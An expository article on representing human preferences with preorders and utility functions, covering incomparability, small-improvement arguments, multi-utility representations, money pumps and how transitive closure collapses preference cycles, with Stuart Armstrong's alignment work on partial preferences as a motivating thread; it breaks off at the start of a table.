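# Preorders and utility functions as representations of human preferences, and what is lost when preference cycles do not close

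## What do a preorder and a utility function each record about a person's preferences?

A preference is a judgment that one option is better than another, or that the two are equally good. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists mostly represent sets of preferences with either a preorder or a utility function. A preorder records which options are at least as good as which others, and it may leave some pairs uncompared. A utility function gives every option a single number, with higher numbers for better options, so it compares every pair. Neither records by itself how strongly someone prefers one option to another, which people can often state. Those statements of strength can contradict one another even when the underlying order is consistent.

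### Four jobs

Suppose a woman is considering four jobs: clerk, baker, teacher and nurse. So far she has judged that teaching and baking are each better than clerking, and that nursing and teaching are equally good. She has not compared baking with teaching or nursing.

The notation x ≾ y means "y is at least as good as x". (Economics texts usually write the same relation from the other side, with x ≿ y for "x is at least as good as y".) The relation is a preorder if it is reflexive, meaning that x ≾ x for every option x, and transitive, meaning that if x ≾ y and y ≾ z, then x ≾ z. The woman never compared nursing with clerking, but clerk ≾ teacher and teacher ≾ nurse, so by transitivity clerk ≾ nurse also goes on the list. Adding every comparison that transitivity implies gives the transitive closure of the original judgements.

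Any two options x and y now stand in one of a few relations:

- She strictly prefers y to x, written x ≺ y, if x ≾ y holds and y ≾ x does not.
- She is indifferent between them, written x ~ y, if both x ≾ y and y ≾ x hold.
- They are incomparable if neither holds.

A relation is complete if it has no incomparable pairs. Her preorder is incomplete because it ranks only four of the six possible pairs of the four jobs. Baker–teacher and baker–nurse are incomparable.

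Economists usually assume completeness, and some treat it as part of being rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that in everyday life people often neither have nor need complete preferences. Someone who is choosing among five objects and knows which one she likes best has no reason to rank the other four.

### Indifference and incomparability

A preorder can leave two options unranked, which is different from ranking them as equally good. Suppose a person can't say which of two jobs is better. If she considered them equally good, a small raise in one would make her prefer it. If she still can't say which is better after the raise, she didn't consider them equally good.

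Suppose the school raises the teacher's salary slightly, and she prefers this improved job, teacher+, to teacher. Because she was indifferent between teaching and nursing, by transitivity she must also prefer teacher+ to nursing, however small the raise. Nurse ≾ teacher ≾ teacher+ already holds, and if teacher+ ≾ nurse also held, then teacher+ ≾ teacher would follow, contradicting her preference for the raise. But she can prefer teacher+ to teacher and still not rank either against baking, because whatever made teaching and baking hard to compare (early mornings against marking, say) has nothing to do with a small amount of money.

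If we record the missing comparisons as ties, baker ~ teacher and baker ~ teacher+ together imply teacher ~ teacher+, which contradicts her preference for the raise. Indifference in a preorder is transitive but incomparability need not be, so recording incomparability as indifference can make a consistent set of judgements inconsistent.

People's choices don't reveal much about whether they rank the options. If a bakery and a school both make someone an offer and she must accept one, she may choose without ranking either above the other. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) therefore describes a person with two relations. The first contains the rankings she finds obvious or easy, and is transitive but may be incomplete. The second comes from her observed choices between pairs, and is complete but may not be transitive. The second must agree with the first wherever the first has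 a ranking.

A preorder can also leave two options unranked for several reasons. She may not have thought about baking, in which case a little reflection would uncover a ranking she already had. Or she might not have a ranking yet, and reflection could settle it either way. Or no amount of thought may settle it, as with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. The preorder omits the ranking in all three cases and doesn't record why.

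### From numbers to orders and back

A utility function U assigns a real number to each job, and it represents a relation ≾ if x ≾ y holds exactly when U(x) ≤ U(y). Whatever the numbers are, this relation is a complete preorder. It is reflexive because every number is less than or equal to itself, transitive because the ordering of numbers is transitive, and complete because, of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other.

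The converse also holds if the set of options is finite. *Theory of Choice*, a set of economics lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, defines U(x) as the number of options that x is at least as good as, including x itself. Suppose the woman, after more thought, ranks baking above clerking but below teaching and nursing. Clerking is at least as good as only itself, so it gets 1, and baking gets 2. Teaching and nursing are each at least as good as all four, so both get 4.

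The formula works for any finite complete preorder. If x ≾ y, then by transitivity y is at least as good as everything that x is at least as good as, so y's count is no lower than x's. If y is strictly better, its count is higher because it also includes y itself, which x's count does not. Conversely, if x ≾ y fails, completeness implies y ≺ x, so U(y) < U(x). Lecture slides from Columbia University prove the same theorem by induction on the number of options. The theorem extends to countable sets, but some complete preorders on uncountable sets have no utility function, and economists add a continuity condition to rule them out.

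*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, illustrates the result with a ranked list. Jill writes her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and equally good ones on the same row. Completeness means that every option has a row, and transitivity means that no option has more than one. Any numbering of the rows that increases up the page is a utility function.

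If someone applies the counting formula to the woman's original judgements, with the blanks left in, it still produces numbers: clerk 1, baker 2, teacher 3, nurse 3.

| Pair | What she said | Her preorder | The numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| clerk, teacher | teaching is better | clerk ≺ teacher | 1 < 3 |
| clerk, baker | baking is better | clerk ≺ baker | 1 < 2 |
| teacher, nurse | equally good | teacher ~ nurse | 3 = 3 |
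| clerk, nurse | nothing | clerk ≺ nurse, by transitivity | 1 < 3 |
| baker, teacher | nothing | incomparable | 2 < 3 |
| baker, nurse | nothing | incomparable | 2 < 3 |

The numbers are consistent with everything she said, but the last two rows contain rankings that she never made. Changing the baker's number from 2 to 5 would fit her judgements equally well and reverse both of those rankings, while changing it to 3 would turn them into ties. If she strictly prefers y to x, then y still has the higher number, but a higher number is no longer evidence of a preference.

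### Order, differences and strengths

Even for a complete preorder, the scores are ordinal, which means that only their order is meaningful, and the sizes of the gaps between them depend on the formula. In the completed ranking, the jobs scored 1, 2, 4 and 4. The score jumps from 2 to 4 because two jobs tie at the top, which doesn't mean that the step from baker to teacher is twice the step from clerk to baker. The scores 1, 2, 3 and 3, or 0, 99, 100 and 100, represent the same preorder, as does the result of applying any strictly increasing function to them. Utility in this sense marks a place in a ranking, and Hausman stresses that it is not a quantity that people seek or accumulate.

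According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists once largely took utility to be an amount of pleasure, until Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could accurately measure such amounts and that social scientists should make only ordinal comparisons.

A ranking doesn't contain enough information to assign numbers whose differences are meaningful. Temperatures in degrees Celsius do have meaningful differences. The gap between 41 and 43 degrees equals the gap between 27 and 29, and the two gaps stay equal if the zero point or the unit changes. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to use gambles to put preferences on this kind of scale. Clerking is assigned 0 and teaching 1. If the woman considers baking for certain exactly as good as a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of teaching and a 70 per cent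 chance of clerking, then baking gets 0.3. The method assumes that she values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes.

A more direct approach is to ask her how much she prefers one job to another and write down the answer. A strength is a signed number s(x, y) for how much someone prefers x to y, with s(y, x) = −s(x, y). If she scores a slight preference as 1 and a clear one as 2, her strengths might be s(teacher, clerk) = 2, s(baker, clerk) = 1 and s(nurse, teacher) = 0. Ties and blanks are still distinct, because a strength of zero records a judgement that two jobs are tied, while a missing strength means she has made no judgement.

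Each strength describes a pair of options and each utility a single option, so four jobs have six strengths but only four utilities. Six strengths stated separately may not be the differences between any four numbers. Suppose she now compares teaching with baking and reports s(teacher, baker) = 1. The signed strengths from teacher to baker to clerk and back to teacher then sum to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. A cycle whose strengths sum to zero is closed. If she had reported 3 instead, the sum would have been 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, and the cycle would not close. Her order is teacher over baker over clerk in both cases, with no circle of strict preferences, but a utility function can reproduce stated strengths exactly only if every cycle is closed.

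Whether a cycle closes depends on the arithmetic of preference strengths. This is unrelated to the transitive closure described earlier, which adds comparisons to an order without using strengths. The woman who answered 3 already has a transitive order over the three jobs, but her cycle still does not close.

### Where the question comes from

The definitions are textbook material. The question of how to turn a preorder into a utility function when cycles may not close comes from a 2019 exchange between Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want), and David Holmes, an academic mathematician. In his research, Armstrong aimed to combine a person's many fragmentary preferences into one utility function that an AI system could act on. He did not believe that people have utility functions, but he expected a utility function to remain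 stable if an AI modified itself, and to transfer easily from one agent or situation to another.

The fragments are what Armstrong calls partial preferences, which are drawn from one of a person's mental models and each compare only some possible worlds. His earlier definition, in *Partial preferences and models* (March 2019), divided the features of a world into foreground variables, which the person is thinking about, and background variables, which she isn't thinking about. Someone deciding whether to walk or run home, for example, is thinking about tiredness and how she will look, but not about Sweden's GDP. Under this definition, a partial preference ranked one set of foreground values above another for any background, as long as the background was the same in both worlds.

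Armstrong (2019), in *Toy model piece #1*, gives the example "the more people smile, the better the world is". The old definition of a partial preference allowed only two values, so it could rank three smiling people above two, but could not also rank two above one in the same preference. He therefore redefined partial preferences as preorders. Let w(n, v) be a world with n smiling people, where v stands for everything else about it. In the preorder for smiling, w(n, v) ≾ w(m, v′) exactly when v = v′ and n ≤ m. This ranks all worlds that differ only in the number of smiling people. Worlds that differ in some other respect remain incomparable, which seems right, since a preference about smiling doesn't determine whether a world at war with more smiling people is better than a world at peace with fewer.

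Holmes had been commenting on the March definition when Armstrong told him it was obsolete. Armstrong wrote that the preorder could express everything he wanted but was "a lot less intuitive for how humans model things". On 9 August Holmes replied to the new version by proposing to record the strength of preferences as well as their order, and to require every cycle to be closed. Armstrong answered two days later that his method, a constrained optimisation, did not assume closed cycles and could be seen as getting as close to them as possible.

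If a person always takes the best option available, the order of her preferences is enough to determine what she does. Holmes granted that only the top option matters in the end, but gave two reasons for recording strength as well. First, information about strength is often available, so it makes sense to use it. Second, when several preferences have to be combined, a method that uses only order may give results that depend heavily on how finely one divides up the world. The second reason seems better, at least for Armstrong's purposes, because combining preferences was the whole point of his programme.

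Armstrong soon replaced preorders with a narrower definition in *Toy model piece #4* (12 September 2019), complaining that preorders allowed far too many kinds of structure and needed a complicated procedure to become utility functions. By the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he was working on how an AI should extend its concepts to unfamiliar situations. The assumption that a utility function can represent human preferences has lasted longer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) finds it in several standard alignment methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs.

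## Which preferences can a preorder express that a utility function cannot?

The main difference is that a preorder can leave two options incomparable, while a utility function ranks every pair. Treating unranked pairs as ties works for some preorders, but the example of the teacher's raise in the previous section showed that it can fail. Much more rarely, a person ranks every pair of infinitely many options in a way that a preorder can express but no assignment of real numbers can reproduce.

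### A small raise

Suppose a woman scores jobs on pay and free time, and considers one job at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on both. Job A scores 10 for pay and 2 for free time, written (10, 2). Job B is (2, 10). Job A+ is job A with a slightly higher salary, (11, 2). She prefers A+ to A because it pays more for the same free time. She does not rank B against either, because B pays much less but leaves her much more time.

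Any utility function U that respects her preference for the raise has U(A) < U(A+). If U(B) is equal to or lower than U(A), then it is lower than U(A+), so U ranks A+ above B. If U(B) is higher than U(A), U ranks B above A. Either way, U includes a strict ranking that she never made.

Philosophers use the same pattern to argue that people's preferences really are incomplete. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, traces the argument to Ronald de Sousa in 1974 and names Ruth Chang as its most thorough defender. Chang's example is a choice between a career in law and a career in philosophy. Few people score careers on two scales, so the argument starts from judgements instead:

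1. She prefers neither career to the other.
2. She prefers the legal career with an extra $1,000 to the legal career without it.
3. She does not prefer the improved legal career to the philosophical one.
4. If she were indifferent between the two original careers, then by step 2 and transitivity she would prefer the improved legal career to the philosophical one.
5. By step 3 she doesn't, so she is not indifferent. Since she has no preference either way, she has not ranked the two careers at all.

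Raleigh objects that step 4 assumes transitivity. Someone who is surer of completeness can reject transitivity instead. If she must rank every pair, then by step 1 she is indifferent between the two careers, and by steps 2 and 3 her preferences are intransitive. The three judgements conflict with completeness and transitivity together, but they don't show which of the two to give up. Raleigh also mentions an experiment by Messerli and Reuter, which suggests that a significant majority of people violate transitivity in such cases.

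None of this affects jobs A, B and A+, where transitivity follows from the scoring rule. Raleigh's objection is about whether the preferences of a person who hesitates between careers form a preorder of this kind or a complete relation with intransitive ties. A utility function cannot represent the preferences in either case.

One can keep the utility function only by rejecting the judgements themselves. Raleigh cites Donald Regan, who argued in 1989 that a fully rational person would never conclude that neither career is better and that the extra $1,000 makes no difference. She would conclude only that she is uncertain which is better. On this view there is a complete ranking, and the preorder has a blank only because she does not know it. That is plausible for someone who has never worked in either profession, but less so for the woman comparing A with B, who knows both scores. She has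 only to find out how much pay an hour of free time is worth to her, and she may never have settled that.

### What a single number can still do

A Richter–Peleg function, named after the economists Marcel Richter and Bezalel Peleg, gives each option one number but meets weaker conditions than a utility function. If a person is indifferent between two options, they get the same number, and if she strictly prefers one to the other, it gets the higher number. If she hasn't ranked two options against each other, their numbers can be equal or in either order.

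Adding the two scores gives such a function for the three jobs. A and B each get 12, and A+ gets 13. The counts for the clerk, baker, teacher and nurse in the previous section are another example.

You can't recover the original preorder from these numbers. Gorno and Monteiro (2021) point out in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* that equal values may mean either that she is indifferent or that she has no ranking. A and B both have 12, so you can't tell from their values which is the case. Unequal values are ambiguous too, because A+ is one point above both A and B, but she ranks it only against A. If y has a higher number than x, you can conclude only that she does not consider x at least as good as y.

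As with the baker's number earlier, other choices fit equally well. Counting free time twice gives A 14, B 22 and A+ 15, so B ranks highest. Counting pay twice gives A 22, B 14 and A+ 24, so B ranks lowest.

Richter–Peleg functions are still useful for choosing. Nothing on a menu is strictly better than an option with the highest number, because a better option would have a higher number. But choosing by the highest number can miss other options that are also unbeaten. With all three jobs on offer, the sum picks A+ alone, although nothing on the menu beats B either. Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2021), in *Representing preorders with injective monotones*, find the same problem in statistics, where researchers often choose the probability distribution with the highest entropy, a numerical measure of uncertainty. One distribution is more uncertain than another if it results from moving probability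 from more likely outcomes to less likely ones. This relation is an incomplete preorder because it does not rank some pairs, such as the probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, 0.4, 0.1. Entropy is a Richter–Peleg function for it, so maximising entropy always finds a distribution that no other candidate beats, but it can miss others that are also unbeaten.

Gorno and Monteiro prove that if a preorder has any Richter–Peleg function, then for each menu it has one that gives the highest number on that menu to exactly the unbeaten options. The function may have to change with the menu, as it does for the three jobs. When all three are available, B and A+ are unbeaten, so they must get equal numbers. When only A and B are available, both are unbeaten, so they must get equal numbers too. A single function that met both requirements would give A and A+ the same number, and so would not represent the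 preference for the raise.

### Several functions at once

A set of utility functions can represent preferences that leave some pairs unranked, which a single function cannot do. In such a set, called a multi-utility representation, y is at least as good as x exactly when every function gives y at least as high a value as x. If one function gives x the higher value and another gives y the higher value, the person has not ranked the pair.

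Every preorder has a multi-utility representation. *Partial Representations of Orderings* (Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon, 2024) credits the idea to Vladimir Levin and its first systematic study to Özgür Evren and Efe Ok. The proof uses, for each option x, the function fₓ that is 1 on everything at least as good as x and 0 on everything else.

- Suppose y ≾ z. If fₓ(y) = 1, then x ≾ y, so by transitivity x ≾ z and fₓ(z) = 1. So no function in the set gives z a lower value than y.
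- Suppose instead that every function gives z at least as high a value as y. One of them is f_y, the function for y itself. By reflexivity f_y(y) = 1, so f_y(z) = 1, which means that y ≾ z.

The proof uses only reflexivity and transitivity. Conversely, any relation that a set of functions represents in this way must be reflexive and transitive, because "at least as high a value" is reflexive and transitive for each function. So preorders are exactly the relations that have a multi-utility representation.

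For the three jobs, the proof produces the last three columns of this table:

| Job | Pay | Free time | Sum | f for A | f for B | f for A+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A+ | 11 | 2 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Pay and free time are enough to represent her preferences without a third function, since she defined those preferences by these two scores, but a single function is not enough.

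Two complete rankings would also represent her preferences. One puts the jobs in the order A, A+, B from worst to best, and the other puts them in the order B, A, A+. They agree only that A+ is better than A, which is all she said. Order theorists call the smallest number of complete rankings that recover a preorder in this way its dimension. *Beyond Scalars* (Moosavi Ramezanzadeh and Beresteanu, 2025) summarizes the classical results, including that the dimension is never more than the size of the largest group of options in which no two are ranked against each other. Here the largest such group has two members, either A and B or A+ and B. The same holds for the clerk, baker, teacher and nurse, if the tied teacher and nurse count as one. One ranking puts the baker above them and the other puts the baker below.

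For these jobs, the functions happen to represent the person's competing considerations. In general, a preorder doesn't support that reading, because the same preorder has many multi-utility representations, and a person who has never thought about pay or free time could make the same three judgements.

*Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, a single-author preprint (Aryal, 2025), describes all the admissible functions at once instead of picking one to represent the preorder. It starts from improvements, written as formal differences such as [A+] − [A]. Adding improvements together and multiplying them by positive numbers gives a cone, a set closed under both operations. A function is admissible if it gives every improvement in the cone a value of at least zero. The admissible functions also form a cone, and Aryal proves that when there are finitely many options, this second cone recovers the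 preorder exactly.

For the three jobs, the only improvement is [A+] − [A], so the cone of admissible functions contains every U with U(A) ≤ U(A+). U(B) can be any number, which represents B's incomparability with A and A+. If she later decides that B is better than A+, this adds the condition U(A+) ≤ U(B) and the cone shrinks. Multi-utility representations were well known before Aryal, but this version makes it easy to see how much a person's judgements leave open. On a finite set, it also turns the question of whether one option is at least as good as another into a system of linear inequalities.

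### No strengths

Like an ordinal utility function, a preorder doesn't record how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Suppose the employer offers a third version of job A, A++, which scores (20, 2). She prefers A++ to A+ and A+ to A. Going by the pay scores, the second raise is nine times the first, but her preorder over A, A+ and A++ would have been the same if A+ had scored (19, 2) instead of (11, 2).

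Aryal describes the cone as adding cardinal content to the order, because it lets one add and compare improvements before giving them numbers. But the cone settles only some comparisons. The step from A to A++ is at least as large as the step from A to A+, since the longer step includes the shorter one. The cone doesn't determine whether the step from A to A+ is larger than the step from A+ to A++, because some admissible functions make the first larger and others the second. She would have to state the strengths of the preferences to settle this.

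### Pay first, free time second

A person can rank every pair of options and still have no utility function, but only if there are uncountably many options. Suppose someone always prefers the better-paid of two jobs, and considers free time only when the pay is exactly equal. Economists call this preference lexicographic because dictionaries order words similarly, by the first letter and then by the second. It is complete and transitive, and it ranks A+ above A and A above B.

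A utility function is easy to find when the scores are whole numbers. If free time runs from 0 to 99, then 100 × pay + free time works, because no amount of free time can make up for one point of pay. If pay can take any real value, no multiplier is large enough, because the difference in pay between two jobs can be arbitrarily small.

No other formula works either. Suppose both scores can take every real value from 0 to 1, and that some utility function U represents her preferences. At each level of pay t, she prefers the job with the most free time, (t, 1), to the job with the least, (t, 0), so U(t, 0) < U(t, 1), and there is an interval between these two values. If s is a higher level of pay than t, she prefers (s, 0) to (t, 1), so the whole interval for s lies above the interval for t. The intervals therefore don't overlap, and each contains a rational number that no other interval contains.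 But there are uncountably many levels of pay and only countably many rational numbers, so U cannot exist.

In 1954 Gérard Debreu found that a complete preorder has a utility function exactly when there is a countable set of options such that whenever x ≺ y, some z in the set has x ≾ z ≾ y. Lexicographic preference fails this condition because any job between (t, 0) and (t, 1) must pay t, so the set would need a different job for each of the uncountably many levels of pay.

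Gorno and Monteiro extend Debreu's condition to incomplete preferences to determine when a Richter–Peleg function exists. They replace single options with groups of options in which no option is strictly better than another, and require that some countable collection of these groups separate every strictly ranked pair. This may require first adding imaginary options to the original ones. Every preorder on a countable set of options satisfies this condition.

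Gorno and Monteiro also describe a preorder on infinite streams of well-being, with one number for each generation. A stream is better if some generation is better off and none is worse off, and reordering finitely many generations makes no difference. In 2003 Basu and Mitra proved that no real-valued function can respect both principles, and Gorno and Monteiro show that this is a case where their condition fails.

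The multi-utility theorem still covers these cases because its proof allows any number of options and functions, although lexicographic preference on this square needs uncountably many functions. This matters little for data about people, since surveys cover finitely many options and salaries come in whole cents. When a utility function can't express a person's preorder, the reason is almost always that she has not ranked some options against each other.

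### Does a choice reveal a ranking?

One objection is that people rank all their options, because a person who has to choose will choose something, and her choice shows what she prefers. The previous section noted that she may pick one job without ranking it above the other, but an objector can fairly ask how anyone could tell.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap, which a preorder can express but a utility function cannot. The test is whether a small improvement to one option settles the choice. An extra dollar does so for someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, but it may not for someone torn between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, who has a preferential gap.

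The test uses only the woman's choices, so choices can give evidence that a ranking is incomplete. Suppose that over many occasions she sometimes takes A over B and sometimes B over A, varies just as much between A+ and B, and always takes A+ over A. If she maximises a utility function and varies her choice only between options with equal utility, then A has the same utility as B, B has the same utility as A+, and A+ has a higher utility than A, which is impossible. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a person with a complete ranking who sometimes misjudges difficult comparisons could make the same choices.

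### Do gaps lead to bad choices?

A more serious objection is that a person with gaps in her preferences will make choices that leave her worse off by her own standards. Decision theorists call a strategy dominated if another available strategy would have been better in some respect she cares about and worse in none.

Suppose she holds job A+ and knows that she will be able to swap it for B, and then swap B for A. She may accept both swaps, because she doesn't prefer A+ to B or B to A. She would then have given up a point of pay for nothing. This is a money pump, similar to the better-known one against strict cycles. Thornley traces it to Chang and to a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and the other axioms of expected utility all assume completeness, so they are weaker if this pump fails.

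Thornley replies that the agent's preferences permit the bad sequence but never force it on her. She can avoid it with a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, she keeps B instead of trading it for A. This doesn't go against her preferences, since she doesn't prefer A to B. Thornley argues that following the policy never will, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance which trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. If she lacks that knowledge or foresight, the loss may be due to that and not to the gap in her preferences.

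Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that gaps in her preferences harm her in a different way, by making her miss gains. Wentworth had earlier defended incomplete preferences but changed his mind. Their example is two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and will change the topping only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. As a pair, they therefore prefer pepperoni to mushroom but do not rank anchovy against either, just as the woman does not rank B against A or A+.

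The friends now receive random offers to change toppings. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that before the offers begin, each agrees to give up his veto. The pair then has a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third. This could be a bad deal for John or David if one of the two changes is offered more often than the other, so they let a random draw decide whether each promise takes effect. They set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. They then have mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which both prefer.

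Wentworth and Lorell call preferences with this pattern strongly incomplete, and claim that any such preferences can be improved in the same way. They also claim that preferences without the pattern fit a utility function once unranked options count as ties. The second claim is correct for a finite preorder, so only the small-improvement pattern can prevent unranked options from being treated as ties.

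The first claim depends on the friends looking ahead when they make their agreement but ignoring the future when they consider each offer, which Wentworth and Lorell list as a weakness. Friends who thought about whole sequences of offers would accept anchovy if they knew pepperoni was coming next, and would need no agreement. The argument is stronger if a designer, or evolution, fixes a shortsighted chooser's preferences in advance, which is one of the cases Wentworth and Lorell suggest.

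*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns planning ahead into a decision rule. At each point, the person may choose any plan acceptable to her that was not strictly worse than another such plan earlier on. If she starts with A+ and can move to B and then to A, she may end with A+ or B but not with A. If she starts with A and can move to B and then to A+, she will not stay at A and miss the raise. Petersen proves that a person who follows the rule neither accepts sure losses nor forgoes sure gains, even if she doesn't know which offers will arrive, as long as she can assign probabilities to them.

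After giving up A+ for B, she refuses to swap B for A, exactly as if she preferred B, so the rule might seem to fill in her preferences gradually. Petersen replies that a choice can be predictable without having been mandatory. A mule that cannot rank hay against water may set off towards the hay, and its destination is then predictable, but it could equally well have gone to the water. For people who meet options they had not foreseen, Petersen proves limits on how far the rule can fill in preferences. It fills in none if no new options appear, and however many choices she faces, some options always remain unranked.

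Her refusal of A also depends on her having once held A+. Another person with the same preferences who had never held A+ could still choose either A or B. A utility function over the three jobs would permit the same choices for both people, so even she does not behave as if she were maximising one.

These replies show only that she can keep the gaps in her preferences without loss, not that she has any reason to. That may be enough for most decision theorists. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, many of them do not regard completeness as a requirement of rationality, and ask only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that the gaps can be filled without contradicting any existing preference. Every preorder meets this condition, by a theorem that Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930. The gaps in her ranking of the three jobs can be filled in five ways: B can go below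 A, level with A, between A and A+, level with A+, or above A+. A utility function can represent only one of the five, and nothing in her preferences favours any of them.

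## What happens to a strict cycle inside a preorder?

A preorder can leave options unranked, but it can't contain a strict cycle any more than a utility function can. This is easy to miss, because a preorder can contain A ≾ B ≾ C ≾ A, which looks like a circle of preferences, and Armstrong called it circular when he introduced his definition. But the three options must then be tied:

- B ≾ C and C ≾ A, so by transitivity B ≾ A.
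- A ≾ B as well, so A ~ B, and the same argument gives B ~ C and C ~ A.

The argument works for a cycle of any length. If someone reports that B is better than A, C is better than B and A is better than C, no preorder contains all three judgements. The usual way to get a preorder from them is to treat A, B and C as tied.

### Australian cities

Armstrong's example of a circular preference is that Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. He expected such preferences to be rare, but wanted a procedure that could handle them. Suppose a woman finds each city in this list nicer than the one before it: Sydney, Melbourne, Adelaide, Perth, Darwin, Brisbane, and Sydney again.

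We can write her judgements as Sydney ≾ Melbourne ≾ Adelaide ≾ Perth ≾ Darwin ≾ Brisbane ≾ Sydney. All six preferences are still strict, because the list includes none of the reverse comparisons.

The next step is to take the transitive closure. A chain of listed comparisons leads clockwise from any city to any other, so the closure contains every comparison in both directions, and all 15 pairs of cities are tied. Bossert and Suzumura (2009) prove in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality* that the closure is the smallest transitive relation containing the original one, so any preorder that keeps her six comparisons must also contain these ties.

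Finally, merge the tied options. Let [x] be the group of all options tied with x, and let [x] ≾ [y] hold exactly when x ≾ y. When a reader asked how cycles vanish at this step, Armstrong replied with a short proof:

- The order of two groups doesn't depend on which members represent them. If x′ is in [x] and x ≾ y, then x′ ≾ x ≾ y, so x′ ≾ y. The same argument works for y.
- The order of the groups is transitive because the order of the options is.
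- Two different groups can't each be at least as good as the other. If [x] ≾ [y] and [y] ≾ [x], then x ≾ y and y ≾ x, so x and y are tied and belong to the same group. By transitivity, a longer circle of groups would reduce to this case.

Any utility function for the groups then gives a number to every option, since each option takes the number of its group.

The six cities form a single group, so they all get the same number. A woman who thought the cities got nicer anticlockwise would end up with the same preorder, and so would a woman who found all six equally nice.

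The merging can also affect cities that were not in the original cycle. Suppose the first woman also finds Darwin nicer than Alice Springs, which is inland. The closure then ranks all six coastal cities above Alice Springs, although she compared it only with Darwin. If she adds that Alice Springs is nicer than Adelaide, it becomes part of a cycle through Adelaide and Darwin and joins the group.

*BlitzRank* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026) uses the same procedure to rank documents by their relevance to a search query. A language model ranks a few documents at a time, and the closure supplies many comparisons that the model never made. If the model puts b above c, c above d and d above b, the three documents form one tier. The rest of the ranking is unaffected, with a above the tier and e and f below it. *BlitzRank* treats a cycle as a sign that the model cannot consistently separate the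 documents. That is reasonable for documents that are about equally relevant, but it describes the woman poorly, because she has a definite view about each pair of neighbouring cities.

In *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025) use software to test decision-analysis methods, which rank options on several criteria. When the methods compared options two at a time, the results violated transitivity in 14.8 per cent of 27 published examples. The software merges a cycle such as B over C over D over B into one tied entry, so nobody has to choose a judgement to delete. This turns every strict preference in the cycle into a tie, though it keeps every comparison on the list and the researchers describe it as discarding no pairwise evidence.

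### A hundred options

One added judgement can turn thousands of strict rankings into ties. Suppose a woman ranks 100 options strictly from first to last by comparing each with the next. Her 99 judgements imply a strict ranking of all 4,950 pairs. If she then judges the last option better than the first, the 100 judgements form a cycle, and their transitive closure ties all 4,950 pairs.

Comparing more pairs would not help. Suppose she had compared all 4,950 pairs directly, and only her answer about the first and last options had failed to fit the ranking. The other 4,949 answers would still include the 99 comparisons between neighbours, so the cycle would still be there and the closure would still tie everything. (A least-squares fit to preference strengths, described later, can keep most of the ranking in this case.)

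The number of ties depends on how far apart the two options are in her ranking. If her one odd answer puts an option above another that is k places higher, where k is at least 2, then k + 1 options merge and k(k + 1)/2 pairs become ties. Putting the twelfth option above the tenth ties only 3 pairs, while putting the last above the first ties all 4,950. Unfortunately, the answer that creates the most ties is also the one her other answers contradict most, so it is probably the one she would be quickest to withdraw.

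### When do the strict preferences survive?

*Remarks on the theory of collective choice* (Suzumura, 1976) introduced what is now called Suzumura consistency. The closure keeps every strict preference when the relation meets this condition, which requires that no cycle contain a strict preference. In other words, if x ≾ … ≾ y, then y ≺ x must not hold.

Suzumura proved that a relation extends to a complete preorder exactly when it is consistent. An extension must keep every comparison in the original relation, and every strict preference must remain strict. Nishimura and Ok explain that without the second requirement, a preorder that made everything indifferent would count as an extension of any relation, including a strict ranking of 100 options.

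Bossert and Suzumura prove the theorem in both directions:

- Suppose the relation has a cycle with a strict preference, x ≾ … ≾ y ≺ x. Any complete preorder that extended it would have x ≾ y by transitivity, but it would also have to keep y ≺ x, which is a contradiction.
- Suppose there is no such cycle. Take the transitive closure and add x ≾ x for every option, which gives a preorder. If a strict preference x ≺ y had become a tie, a chain of comparisons would lead from y back to x. Together with x ≺ y, this chain would be a cycle of the kind just ruled out. So the preorder keeps every strict preference, and Szpilrajn's theorem from the previous section guarantees that its gaps can be filled.

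With finitely many options, one can choose an unranked pair x and y, add x ≾ y and whatever follows by transitivity, and repeat until every pair is ranked. No step turns a strict preference into a tie, because that would require y ≾ x to hold already, and x and y were unranked. For infinite sets, Bossert and Suzumura's proof uses Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice.

Gorno and Monteiro show that if there are only countably many options, consistency is also necessary and sufficient for a relation to have a Richter–Peleg function. A list of judgements with a strict preference anywhere on a cycle therefore has no such function. To check a finite list, one can take its transitive closure, group the tied options, and see whether any group contains two options that the original list ranked strictly.

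### Transitivity and acyclicity

Consistency is weaker than transitivity but stronger than acyclicity, which rules out only cycles in which every preference is strict. The table shows the differences for three options. Each row lists all of one person's judgements, except trivial ones such as A ≾ A.

| Judgements | Transitive | Consistent | Acyclic | Transitive closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
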